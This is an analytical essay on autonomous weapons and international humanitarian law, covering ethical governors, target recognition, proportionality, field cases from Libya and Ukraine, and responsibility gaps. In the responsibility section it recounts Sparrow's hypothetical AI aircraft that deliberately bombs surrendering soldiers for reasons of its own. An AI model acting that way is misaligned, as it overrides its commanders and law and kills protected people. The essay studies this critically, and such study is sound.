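The governor's demonstrations tested whether its logic worked. Given correct statements about a scene, the software blocked an attack that a coded rule prohibited, and it found a release point that met the coded limits on harm. But the perception system in the simulation had already identified the targets, the map already marked the cemetery and the hospital, and the laboratory had made up the figures for the weapons. The researchers stated that accurate target identification was a major assumption. They did not compare the governor's choices with those of soldiers or military lawyers facing the same scenes, although Arkin's argument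 depends on that comparison.

The test of the responsibility advisor was smaller still. An experimenter posed as a new user and tried to start two missions, the cemetery and one taken from a video called "Apache Rules the Night". In the video, a helicopter crew fires on three insurgents who are planting a bomb, killing two and wounding one, and is then told to kill the wounded man. This case suits Arkin's argument better than the cemetery does, because the people in it probably did break the law. The advisor displayed the right rules on prisoners and the wounded. The experiment could not show whether a real operator would have obeyed them, and Arkin and colleagues said they were still studying whether the advice changed what people did.

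The Army's view of the work is also unclear. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that "you never really know" whether the Pentagon will use a project, because it gives little or no feedback.

### Why the rules are hard to code

The main technical criticism of the governor is that it depends on labels from a separate perception system. If that system labels a farmer with a shovel as a combatant with high certainty, the robot can still kill him even if every later step works perfectly. The certainty threshold doesn't prevent this, because it only withholds fire when certainty is low.

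Missing labels are also a problem, because a prohibition blocks an attack only if its formula comes out true. If the map does not show a clinic that opened last week, the software will not produce a statement that the target is near a medical facility, and the prohibition will not apply. Designers could require positive evidence that no protected site is nearby, but in a town that evidence would rarely be available, and the robot might never fire.

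The other difficulty is the law's language. In a chapter published by UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, Arkin acknowledges that ethical rules and codes are usually abstract, have conditions that are open to interpretation, may not make clear what action they require, and can conflict with one another. The prototype sensibly handles conflicts by always putting prohibitions ahead of obligations, but it has no comparable way to resolve questions of interpretation. The algorithm treats "surrendered" as a fact the robot already has, but a court might spend weeks deciding whether a man who ran out of a building with one hand raised had surrendered.

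Arkin replies, in part, that much of the law is easier than this. He told the website Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". He also expects accurate identification to become possible eventually, and the robot can hold its fire until then. But he counts the coding itself among the unsolved problems and calls the whole design "very preliminary".

His reply works well for some rules and badly for others. The laboratory's scenarios prohibited attacks outside the mission area, on cultural property and on hospitals, and these prohibitions depend mainly on location, which a good map can supply. The rules on surrender and on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities depend instead on what a person is doing and why. A governor could therefore be useful soon for keeping weapons away from known protected sites, on remotely piloted drones as well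 as autonomous ones. It is much further from replacing a soldier's judgement about people.

### Later attempts to code the rules

Later work has mostly made the coding more general and the checking more rigorous. At the US Naval Postgraduate School, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues complained that earlier approaches were either highly abstract or hard-wired into a single robot, so nobody else could reuse them. Their system for unmanned vehicles at sea checks a mission for constraint violations before and during its execution. In one test, an underwater vehicle had to search an area while staying out of prohibited regions.

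Researchers at the school have since developed a command language for describing missions and a formal vocabulary of mission terms. A computer can translate a mission into this vocabulary and check whether the plan satisfies the ethical constraints, so an officer can find and change a forbidden order before launch. This check covers only the plan and the facts written into it, so a person or machine must still notice if a fishing boat drifts into a permitted area.

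In his chapter for UNODA, Arkin describes several other projects. The philosopher Sean Welsh extended the governor with deontic logic, a formal logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions. British researchers developed methods for proving that an unmanned aircraft's software will choose the most ethical available plan, using rules from civil aviation. Arkin's own group adapted the governor for a small robot that steps in when the relationship between a Parkinson's patient and a carer starts to go wrong, using rules from occupational therapy manuals. Most of these projects moved away from killing to settings where the rules are clearer or mistakes do less harm. Arkin wrote in 2017 that use on the battlefield was probably still "a decade or two away".

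A different approach would use language models, which can apply rules of engagement written in ordinary English to a description of a scene. An army could have a model draft the constraints and lawyers check each one before the mission. That would fit Arkin's design well, because people could still read and correct the rules. It would also speed up a slow job, though a lawyer reviewing hundreds of drafts might miss a bad one.

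An army could instead let the model judge each attack as it happens. A model might handle a vague term such as "hostile intent" better than a fixed formula, since it can take many details of a scene into account. But nobody could then list the rules it was applying, and Arkin and colleagues relied on such a list when they asked operators to accept every obligation in advance. The model's judgment would also depend on the description it received. If it worked directly from camera images, one network would both identify people and judge whether the robot may attack them, so testers would find it harder to tell whether an error came from the identification or the judgment.

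## Telling combatants from civilians and weighing the harm to civilians

In Afghanistan, American soldiers once saw a group cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy had attacked before. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns and the group for men, because nobody was wearing a headscarf. The women had taken off their scarves to carry the grass. The soldiers thought an attack was coming and opened fire. They killed one person and injured four, all between six and seventeen years old.

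In *Beyond the Ban*, Lena Trabucco and Heller, both at the University of Copenhagen, use this case to work out what an attacker must judge correctly. A machine in the soldiers' place would have had to judge the same things correctly before Arkin's governor could help, because the governor relies on labels from other software.

### What a weapon has to recognise

Detecting a person is the easiest part. The Korean sentry guns do it with infrared sensors, which pick up body heat, and ordinary camera software finds people in most clear pictures taken at close range. In pictures taken from high up, a person may cover only a few pixels, which makes detection much less reliable.

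It is harder to tell whether that person is a combatant. A classifier, software that sorts images into categories, can learn from examples to recognize a uniform, a badge or a rifle. This may be enough when two regular armies fight in uniform. But army medics also wear uniforms, and attackers must spare them. Heyns points out in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* that a hunter or a police officer may carry a gun. In many insurgencies the fighters dress like everyone else, so a camera can detect no difference except perhaps a gun.

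Direct participation in hostilities is even harder to recognise, because usually only a person's conduct reveals it. Sensors can record that a man stopped by a road, dug for ten minutes and left something in the hole. Telling whether he buried a bomb or repaired a water pipe requires facts the sensors didn't record, such as who uses the road and whether the pipe broke last week. According to *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), direct participation means a person's specific involvement in acts of hostility, as distinct from the general conduct of the war. So a civilian who drives shells to a gun that is firing probably counts as a direct participant, while one who drives shells from a factory to a distant depot probably doesn't, even though their trucks may look identical.

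Surrender may be easier to recognise than other conduct. Trabucco and Heller argue that recognising it takes little understanding of context, because the law looks for an act that clearly expresses an intention to surrender, such as raising a white flag or both hands. They expect that machines will eventually recognise such acts, if they can't already. This is plausible when the person surrendering is standing in the open.

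The law also protects people who are too badly hurt to signal surrender. A soldier lying still in the grass may be unconscious from a wound, asleep, or aiming a rifle. The law would protect him only if he were unconscious from a wound, but a thermal camera might show much the same warm, motionless shape in all three cases. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an imagined mission in which a drone that detects wounded soldiers reports them to its operator, which at least brings a person into the decision.

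Objects can raise the same difficulty. Trabucco and Heller describe a parked civilian truck loaded with building supplies. An attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck rather than a tank, that it is civilian, and that it isn't carrying ammunition. A good camera could show all of this except the load, which may be under a tarpaulin.

Trabucco and Heller also mention a simple remedy from the lawyer Marco Sassòli: let machines attack only those categories that are lawful targets beyond question. They think this would essentially guarantee that the weapons obey the rule of distinction. That claim is too strong, because the remedy would guarantee only that the list of targets was lawful, and a machine could still put a farmer in the wrong category.

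### Heyns's objections and concessions

In his 2013 report, Heyns doubted that autonomous weapons could obey the rule of distinction because their sensors were inadequate, they could not understand context, and programmers would have to turn the law's definitions into code. Protocol I defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, which gives programmers little to encode. Heyns expected the worst problems in insurgencies and in cities, where an attacker often has to identify fighters by interpreting what they do.

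The objection about sensors has weakened since 2013, and Heyns later wrote that machines would comply with the law in more and more cases as technology advanced. The objection about context has weakened less, because a sharper camera does not reveal whether a water pipe broke last week. Newer models that combine pictures with text could use that fact only if somebody supplied it.

Heyns also concedes to Arkin that humans are not always better than robots at telling combatants from civilians, and that a robot, which need not protect itself, could go closer to a stranger and fire only if the stranger fired first. In his later article, Heyns adds that this would make it easier for a robot to respect the legal presumption that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. He thinks it could save a great number of lives over many such encounters.

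A robot that waits for the other side to fire can interpret conduct much more easily, since a person who shoots at it is very probably taking part in the fighting. It must still identify the shooter, which may be difficult in a crowded street. A ground robot with a gun can shoot back, but a small drone that attacks by flying into its target and exploding cannot use this tactic in the same way. An army that relied on the tactic everywhere would also give up many lawful attacks, such as those on soldiers who have not noticed the robot.

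Heyns concluded in 2013 that autonomous weapons would probably obey the rules in some situations but not in others. He thought that a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, but that one that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. Trabucco and Heller are more hopeful about machines, but they too think it depends on the situation. They want researchers to identify the kinds of combat in which machines would do better or worse than soldiers.

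### The same classifier in a village and on a battlefield

The situation matters because even an accurate classifier can flag more civilians than fighters when fighters are a small share of the population. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians, and an army uses it in a village of 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters. It flags 19 of the fighters, but it also flags 5% of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. Only 28% of the 68 people flagged are fighters, so a weapon that killed everyone flagged would kill more than two civilians for every fighter.

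The army then uses the same classifier on a battlefield with 900 fighters and 100 civilians:

| | Village | Battlefield |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters present | 20 | 900 |
| Civilians present | 980 | 100 |
| Fighters flagged | 19 | 855 |
| Civilians flagged | 49 | 5 |
| Fighters as a share of those flagged | 28% | 99.4% |

In general, let p be the share of fighters among the people present, s the share of fighters that the classifier flags, and f the share of civilians that it wrongly flags. Then the share of flagged people who really are fighters is

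ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Only p differs between the two places. Each civilian has the same 5% chance of being wrongly flagged in both, but the village has almost ten times as many civilians. For 95% of the flagged people in the village to be fighters, the classifier could wrongly flag only one of the 980 civilians, so its error rate for civilians would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

This is also a problem for the certainty threshold in Arkin's governor. Suppose the developers tested the classifier on pictures in which half the people were fighters. In that test, 95% of the people it flagged would be fighters, so the developers might have the software report 95% certainty. In the village, only 28% of the people it flagged would be fighters. The developers could correct for this if they knew how many of the villagers were fighters, but an army fighting insurgents usually doesn't know that.

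Arkin could answer that a robot has time to look again. If the second look were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, the classifier would flag about 18 fighters and two or three civilians twice. Fighters would then make up 88% of the people flagged twice, a large improvement. But the errors would rarely be independent, because a sickle that looks like a rifle from one angle may well look like one from the next. A second look helps most if it adds new information, such as a closer view or the person's response to a warning.

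### Testing people and machines on the same cases

The setting affects soldiers in the same way. A soldier who correctly identified 97% of fighters and 97% of civilians would be more accurate than the machine. In the village, he would pick out about 19 fighters and 29 civilians, so only about 40% of the people he picked would be fighters. Comparing this with the machine's 99% on the battlefield would make the soldier look far worse, although he makes fewer mistakes. A fair test has to give people and machines the same scenes, information and time to decide.

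Heyns proposes a comparison of this kind, modelled on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by their answers. Experts would look at the results of attacks and try to tell whether a human or a machine had directed each one. If the machines consistently matched or beat the humans, Heyns would say that they can do "proper targeting".

Such a test would stop experts from favouring humans, but it would not show how accurate the machine is. Experts might recognise the machine's attacks because it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, or because it makes strange ones that no soldier would make. If they could not tell the machine's attacks from the soldiers', both might be performing badly. So the testers would also have to establish who was really a fighter and count the errors, which is easy in a staged exercise but often very hard after a real attack.

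Heyns also thinks it is not enough for a machine to match the average soldier. He compares the machine to a medical specialist, from whom the law expects more skill than from a general practitioner. He adds that the people who judge soldiers are often soldiers themselves and tend to be lenient, so a machine that only had to meet the human standard would be held to a lenient one. This is a reasonable argument for strict testing, but more civilians would die if strict testing kept out a machine that was clearly better than the soldiers it would replace.

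The available figures on soldiers mostly come from real wars, where nobody controlled the conditions. Trabucco and Heller report that friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and armoured fighting vehicles lost. These soldiers failed to recognise their own side's vehicles, which they had trained with for years. But friendly fire's share of the vehicle losses is high partly because the Iraqis destroyed only eight. To work out an error rate, we would also need to know how often the crews identified a vehicle correctly.

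Trabucco and Heller write that misidentification caused nearly half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Heller later cited a higher figure, 70%, for civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Both figures show that people often make this mistake, but not how a machine would have done in the same places.

Experiments suggest why people mistake civilians for combatants. Trabucco and Heller describe research in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. They also cite evidence that gunners tend to take an unknown vehicle for an enemy one because they expect to meet the enemy. They argue that a machine wouldn't assume that civilians are armed just because it is armed itself. That is probably true, but a machine trained mostly on pictures of combat will, like the gunners, tend to label an unknown vehicle as an enemy.

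### How well machines recognise military targets in tests

In one of the few published comparisons of soldiers and software, soldiers were better at recognising tanks, which are much easier to recognise than insurgents. Nordot, citing Bloomberg figures from 2024, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Project Maven, an American military programme that uses AI to find targets in images, managed about 60%, and only 30% in snow.

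Software has improved since then, but a more recent European test shows how far performance can drop in unfamiliar surroundings. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available models on new footage from a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. The 80 videos showed people, civilian cars and military vehicles, including Soviet-designed tanks, sometimes behind trees or in snow. The models could not have learned from the footage because it was unpublished.

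The best model reached an average precision of almost 30%. This score reflects how many objects a model finds, how many false alarms it raises and how accurately it locates each object. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that the model was wrong about 70% of the targets. All the models had trouble with small objects seen from the air. Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved their results on aerial views but made them worse at ground level.

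Liezenga and colleagues' scores are probably lower than what armies can achieve, because an army would train its models on military images, which the researchers conclude is still necessary. But their test was also easier than telling combatants from civilians. They merged tanks and family cars into one "vehicle" class and had only one class for people, so a model could have scored 100% without being able to tell a soldier from a child.

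High test scores can also be misleading. Classifiers have for several years scored near 99% on MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images of military vehicles in use since the late 1990s. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), researchers have known for some time that much of this success comes from the ground around the vehicles, because the training and test images share the same backgrounds. When Belloni and colleagues removed the background, one trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Hiding the vehicle and leaving the background lowered it to 27%. Another team trained a network on backgrounds alone, and it still got over 40% right, compared with about 10% for guessing among the ten vehicle types.

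A network can identify vehicles without seeing their surroundings. Heiligers and Huizing reported 97.2% accuracy with images that showed only the target. But a network trained on complete images may learn to recognize the field instead of the tank, and nobody would notice until it was used on tanks somewhere else. Heller proposes that a state should prove a weapon's reliability before using it. That proof would therefore have to come from tests in places and seasons, and against enemies, that were not in the training data.

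### Decoys, camouflage and disguise

An enemy will also try to fool the machine. Ukrainians already discuss dummy targets as a defence against AI-guided drones, for instance in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). If a drone hits a wooden tank in a field, the attacker loses a drone and no civilian gets hurt, but a dummy tank next to a block of flats would be far more dangerous for the residents.

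Camouflage mainly makes it harder to tell one type of vehicle from another. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a set of test pictures, mostly close-ups, of military vehicles under branches, netting and special camouflage material. The vehicles usually remain clearly visible, but the covering hides the details that separate similar types. Confusing two kinds of enemy howitzer would often make no legal difference. But some armies use armoured ambulances with the same hull as their troop carriers, and a net could hide the red cross that tells them apart.

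Civilians are in most danger when fighters disguise themselves as civilians. Armin Krishnan, whom Trabucco and Heller cite, argues that insurgents could easily trick robots by concealing their weapons. Two military lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, reply that weaker forces have been fooling human soldiers this way for centuries. That is a fair answer, but a trick that fools one copy of a classifier will probably fool every other copy until the developers change the software, whereas soldiers differ from one another. The trick may also make no sense to a human. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn mentions a study in which changing a single pixel made vision software classify a picture completely differently.

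### What happened in Libya

The best-known report of an autonomous attack on people was published in March 2021 by a UN panel of experts on Libya. It described an offensive a year earlier by forces of the UN-backed government against those of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. According to the panel, such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

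The panel did not say for certain that the weapons had killed anyone autonomously, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out, although newspapers reported the attacks as perhaps the first time that killer robots had hunted people. The word "or" leaves open which weapons made the attacks, and the panel also wrote that the weapons had engaged the convoys "remotely". In Rešlová's case study for law students, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepts that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but says we don't know whether it did. The same fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, so it is hard to say which weapon caused which deaths.

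According to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, STM, the manufacturer of the Kargu-2, had advertised that machine learning let the drone act against vehicles and people, but after the UN report it denied that the drone could strike autonomously. These statements don't settle whether it can.

Even if the attack was autonomous, it would provide little evidence about whether such weapons can tell lawful targets from protected people, because the panel did not report whether any of the weapons targeted a civilian or a wounded soldier, or how often they missed.

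### Autonomous targeting in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe the drone chose its own final target. It had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in its group sent any radio signals. Investigators also found a small Nvidia computer with stored pictures of the terrain, and code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise.

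The Ukrainians think an operator sends a Russian AI-controlled attack drone to a place such as a petrol station, and the drone then picks a target there, such as a propane tank. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), one of these drones hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three people.

Ukraine, a party to the war, supplied most of this evidence. The Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Still, the missing antenna and the stored code are much stronger evidence of autonomy than anything published about Libya.

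If the account is right, a person had already chosen a petrol station in a city and the drone was looking for objects, so it did not mistake civilians for soldiers. The case shows that a weapon that targets only objects can still kill the people near them. Similar weapons may spread quickly, since the computer costs only a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that buyers can get the computer through resale markets, although Nvidia does not sell it in Russia.

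Most AI weapons in this war have been less autonomous. Until recently, according to Meduza, both sides used machine vision on a large scale only for the last part of an attack, when the drone locks on to a target an operator has already chosen. But a former Ukrainian defence minister has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own, and Ukrainian intelligence reports that Russia has drones and cruise missiles that can do so, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*.

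NATO countries are working on similar systems. In a Swedish trial in January 2026, a drone found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) reports that a pilot stood by but did not have to step in. According to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), people had set the limits of the mission and drawn the map the drone relied on. A single hit on a test range shows that the system can work, but not how often it would pick the wrong target with farm machinery and civilian trucks nearby.

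These cases mostly involve attacks on objects, which are easier to get right than attacks on people. Few civilian things give off a signal like a military radar's, and as Kallenborn says, a child won't have a powerful radar in a backpack. Tanks have a distinctive shape and are military objectives by nature. But whether a person is a lawful target can depend on a gesture or on what they did a minute ago. The International Committee of the Red Cross said in 2021 that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain types of military objects, for limited periods and in places without civilians. So a good record with these weapons would be weak evidence that similar machines could safely pick out fighters in a town.

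### How much of proportionality a machine could calculate

The rule of proportionality would apply even to a weapon that always recognised its target. Software can estimate the harm to civilians, as the governor does when it searches for a release point. The estimate depends on the weapon's blast radius, the strength of nearby buildings and how many civilians are likely to be there. Software could probably make this estimate faster and more consistently than a tired officer.

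But the estimate depends on correctly distinguishing civilians from fighters. If a machine misclassifies three farmers beside a truck as fighters, it leaves them out of the civilian harm and may even count them as a reason to attack. Each such mistake makes the attack appear more proportionate. In the village example, the machine would leave all 49 wrongly flagged civilians out of the calculation.

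Military advantage is much harder to calculate. Suppose an enemy tank column is an hour away from a bridge, and destroying the bridge would save a city. By the afternoon the column has crossed, and destroying the bridge would achieve little. The bridge and the houses around it look the same as before, so the weapon's sensors can't detect the change. The weapon would need up-to-date information about both armies and its own commander's plans. Heyns thinks that each attack must be judged in its circumstances, and that this counts against a single algorithm that supplies all the answers in advance. Lawyers also explain the rule with ideas such as "common sense", "good faith" and what a reasonable military commander would do, and Heyns doubts that programmers can readily turn these into code.

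Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that armies could keep the software's information up to date, and that human commanders misjudge military advantage too. Heyns accepted in 2013 that humans also launch attacks on a flawed understanding of the situation. But it is harder to compare how well commanders and software weigh military advantage against civilian harm than how well they identify combatants. A tester can often establish whether a particular man was a fighter, but experienced officers may disagree about how many civilian deaths would be justified by destroying a bridge.

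Heyns's blind comparison might therefore be more useful for weighing harm to civilians than for distinction. The legal standard refers to what a reasonable commander would decide, so if experienced commanders could not tell the machine's decisions from their colleagues', that would be some evidence that the machine meets it. The evidence would not be conclusive, because a machine could learn to imitate past decisions and still fail in a new kind of battle.

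### Letting commanders set the limits in advance

One way around the problem is to leave the value judgement to a person. Heyns, citing Kastan, mentions a proposal that commanders make the proportionality assessments, at least at first, while machines handle other parts of an attack. A commander could do this by setting thresholds before the mission. For example, the weapon might be allowed to destroy a rocket launcher if it estimated no more than two civilian deaths, but a supply truck only if it estimated none. The weapon would then only have to estimate the harm and compare it with the threshold.

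Heyns makes a point about distinction that also answers arguments of this type. He says that if an army sends a weapon to a place without civilians, the person who chose the place has made the decisions about distinction and proportionality. If a weapon finds one particular person by facial recognition, the programmer who named that person has made the distinction. In neither case has the machine necessarily acted with full autonomy. By the same reasoning, a commander who accepts two civilian deaths for a launcher has already made the proportionality judgement, and the weapon only applies it.

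If this is right, the thresholds may allow an army to use the weapon lawfully, which is what a commander cares about, even though they don't show that the machine can judge proportionality. This would also fit the way the law assigns duties. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) quotes Sassòli as saying that "only human beings are addressees" of international humanitarian law, so the commander has to obey the rule whatever the software does.

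One way the thresholds can go wrong is by going out of date. The commander may have accepted two civilian deaths because the launchers were firing at a city, but by the time the weapon finds a launcher, its crew may have run out of rockets. Heyns similarly says of facial recognition that the time between sending the weapon and the attack affects whether the human really made the decision.

Expected civilian deaths can also add up across strikes, and Heyns notes that the law judges an attack as a whole rather than each engagement within it. If a group of drones finds ten launchers and each strike is expected to kill two civilians, every strike stays within the limit, but the expected total is 20. The commander may have had only one or two launchers in mind, and the tenth may be worth much less than the first. A limit on the total and an expiry time would help with both problems. The commander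 would still have to anticipate what the weapon might find, which becomes harder the longer it searches and the larger the area it covers.

### Calling off an attack

Heyns thinks autonomous weapons may comply more easily with the rule on precautions in attack than with the other two rules. A drone can circle above a target for a long time and calculate the angle of attack that endangers the fewest civilians, which a pilot who is low on fuel or under fire often can't do.

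Cancelling an attack is harder. Heyns thinks the law seems to assume that a human on the spot can do it. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so no operator could have called them off after launch if people had walked up to the propane tanks. This will be a common problem, because armies want autonomous weapons partly for places where the enemy jams radio links. Artillery crews can't call back a shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or so, whereas a drone may search for hours.

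Designers could program the weapon to break off an attack whenever it detects people close to the target. It would not need to tell soldiers from civilians. Detecting people is the easiest kind of recognition, although the European tests suggest that even this is unreliable from high up. The rule would be most useful for weapons that attack radars, fuel tanks or parked vehicles. But it would prevent many lawful attacks, since enemy soldiers usually stand near their own equipment, and an enemy who learned of the rule could protect a tank by posting a few people next to it.

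## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully

An autonomous weapon will sometimes kill someone it should have spared, however carefully an army tests it. Suppose an army sends an attack drone over a stretch of front line that all civilians have left. The drone has passed its tests, including hundreds of staged surrenders, and the officer who launches it follows every instruction. An enemy soldier drops his rifle, ties his white undershirt to a tent pole and waves it. Anyone watching would understand that he is surrendering. But the drone's software mistakes the pole for a missile launcher, an error it has never made before, and the drone kills him.

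A soldier who shoots someone he knows is surrendering commits a war crime, but when an autonomous weapon fires the shot, it is hard to identify a criminal. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for harm done by machines that learn. With weapons, the gap arises when a machine causes an unlawful death and it would be unfair to hold any human responsible.

### Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly take the blame

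In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it was avenging other robots. Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial.

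Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

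The commander is a more natural candidate, because we already hold officers responsible when a shell lands off target. But Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence the choice but don't determine it. He also thinks we can't hold the machine responsible, because blame makes sense only for something we could punish, and punishment requires an offender whose suffering can move us. A machine capable of such suffering would be a person in the moral sense, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would risk one person's life instead of another's.

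Sparrow objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths they cause, though he accepts that nobody may be to blame for some deaths in war. He thinks we owe it even to our enemies that someone answer for killing them, because otherwise we treat them like vermin. He also argues that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why, and that armies would behave worse if nobody could prosecute war crimes. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

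The argument is much weaker for the drone and the undershirt, because the drone had no reasons of its own and simply misclassified a pole. Sparrow concedes that the comparison with artillery may be close enough if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that its actions are hard to predict. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) extends this reply to Sparrow's own example, because the commander could choose whether to switch the weapon on and foresee that it might make errors.

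*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, contends that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption. It seems odd that a machine could choose freely enough to excuse its commander but not to be blamed itself. Sparrow answers with the example of child soldiers, who decide whom to shoot but are too young to be responsible for it. The example may help his critics more, though, because recruiting children under fifteen is itself a war crime, so a court can convict the recruiter without asking whether he foresaw any particular killing.

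### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A commander may be morally to blame for an unlawful killing without being criminally liable. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that a prosecutor must show that the accused caused the death and did so with intent, knowledge or recklessness. Recklessness means accepting a known risk. Negligence, or failing to guard against a risk that a careful person would have foreseen, is normally not enough for a war crime. Under the general rule of the International Criminal Court's statute, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events".

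The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, separates easy cases from hard ones. In the easy cases, a programmer who deliberately made a weapon shoot prisoners would be guilty, and so would an officer who recklessly sent a weapon into a city when it could not tell targets apart. In a hard case, nobody acts intentionally or recklessly, but the weapon still commits a serious violation. The undershirt killing is a hard case, so neither the programmers nor the operator nor the commander would be guilty.

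Heyns considered whether commanders could be held responsible under the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes superiors guilty if they knew or should have known that a subordinate was going to commit a crime and did nothing to prevent it, or if they failed to punish it afterwards. A robot seems rather like a subordinate, but Heyns doubted that commanders would understand its programming well enough to justify convicting them. Crootof finds further problems. Software has no intentions, so it cannot commit the crime that the commander is supposed to prevent. The commander also cannot punish it, and may be unable to stop it if it fires faster than a person can react.

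The commander must also have had some warning. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Crootof argues that merely knowing a weapon can act unpredictably should not count as warning, because every soldier can too. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a system working at machine speed may give no warning before it does harm, and concludes that command responsibility makes the problem worse.

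The lack of warning excuses only the first killing. An officer who knew about the undershirt and sent out the same drone the next day would be accepting a known risk. Human Rights Watch (2015), which Crootof quotes, asked whether one robot's unlawful act would put commanders on notice about that robot alone or about every robot of its make. The notice should surely cover every robot of that make if they run the same software, since they would probably make the same mistake.

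It is also harder to claim that nobody foresaw a killing when a weapon is used many times. Suppose the tests had shown that the drone misreads one surrender in a thousand, and the army expects its drones to encounter 5,000 surrendering soldiers. The army cannot know which soldiers will die, but it can expect five deaths on average, and the chance of none is under 1% (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). It is unclear whether a court would treat near-certainty that someone will die as knowledge of any particular killing. A court that did so might, by the same reasoning, convict artillery officers, who know that some shells will go astray.

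Heyns thought that if every candidate for responsibility proves unsuitable, armies could use the weapons with impunity, and that a weapon which makes responsibility impossible should be unlawful. O'Connell also uses accountability to argue that a human should make the decision to kill. Crootof replies that a weapon's lawfulness has never depended on whether an individual can be held responsible for its violations. Human rights law gives Heyns better support, because a state violates the right to life simply by failing to investigate an unlawful killing and hold those responsible to account. But this duty doesn't always require a conviction. If the investigation found that nobody was at fault, the state could arguably meet the duty by publishing the findings and compensating the family.

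### Suing the manufacturer

The soldier's family might instead sue the company that built the drone, since a civil claim does not require a guilty mind. Heyns discusses a proposal to treat such weapons like defective products, for which the maker pays whether or not it was careless. He points out that courts had hardly tested these rules on robots. Many people help build such a system, and probably none understands how all its parts interact. The family would also have to bring the case in a foreign country, perhaps the one whose army killed their son, which few families could afford.

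There are good reasons to hold the makers responsible too. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, stresses that companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before it is deployed. But the text that government experts drafted for the 2026 UN talks assigns these companies no responsibility, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026).

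### Stray shells and soldiers who commit crimes

If a faulty shell had killed the same soldier, probably nobody would have stood trial, and few people would want to ban artillery because of it. But a gun crew chooses its target before the shell goes wrong, whereas the drone went wrong in choosing the target. This difference matters to Sparrow, who thinks someone must be responsible for the decision about who dies, but it matters less to a criminal court, which would find no guilty mind in either case.

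If a soldier unlawfully kills someone out of revenge, a court can convict the soldier, but it can also convict the commander only if the conditions for command responsibility are met. If an autonomous drone does the killing, there is no main culprit. But a soldier who kills by honest mistake usually isn't a war criminal either. The United States never publicly punished anyone for shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

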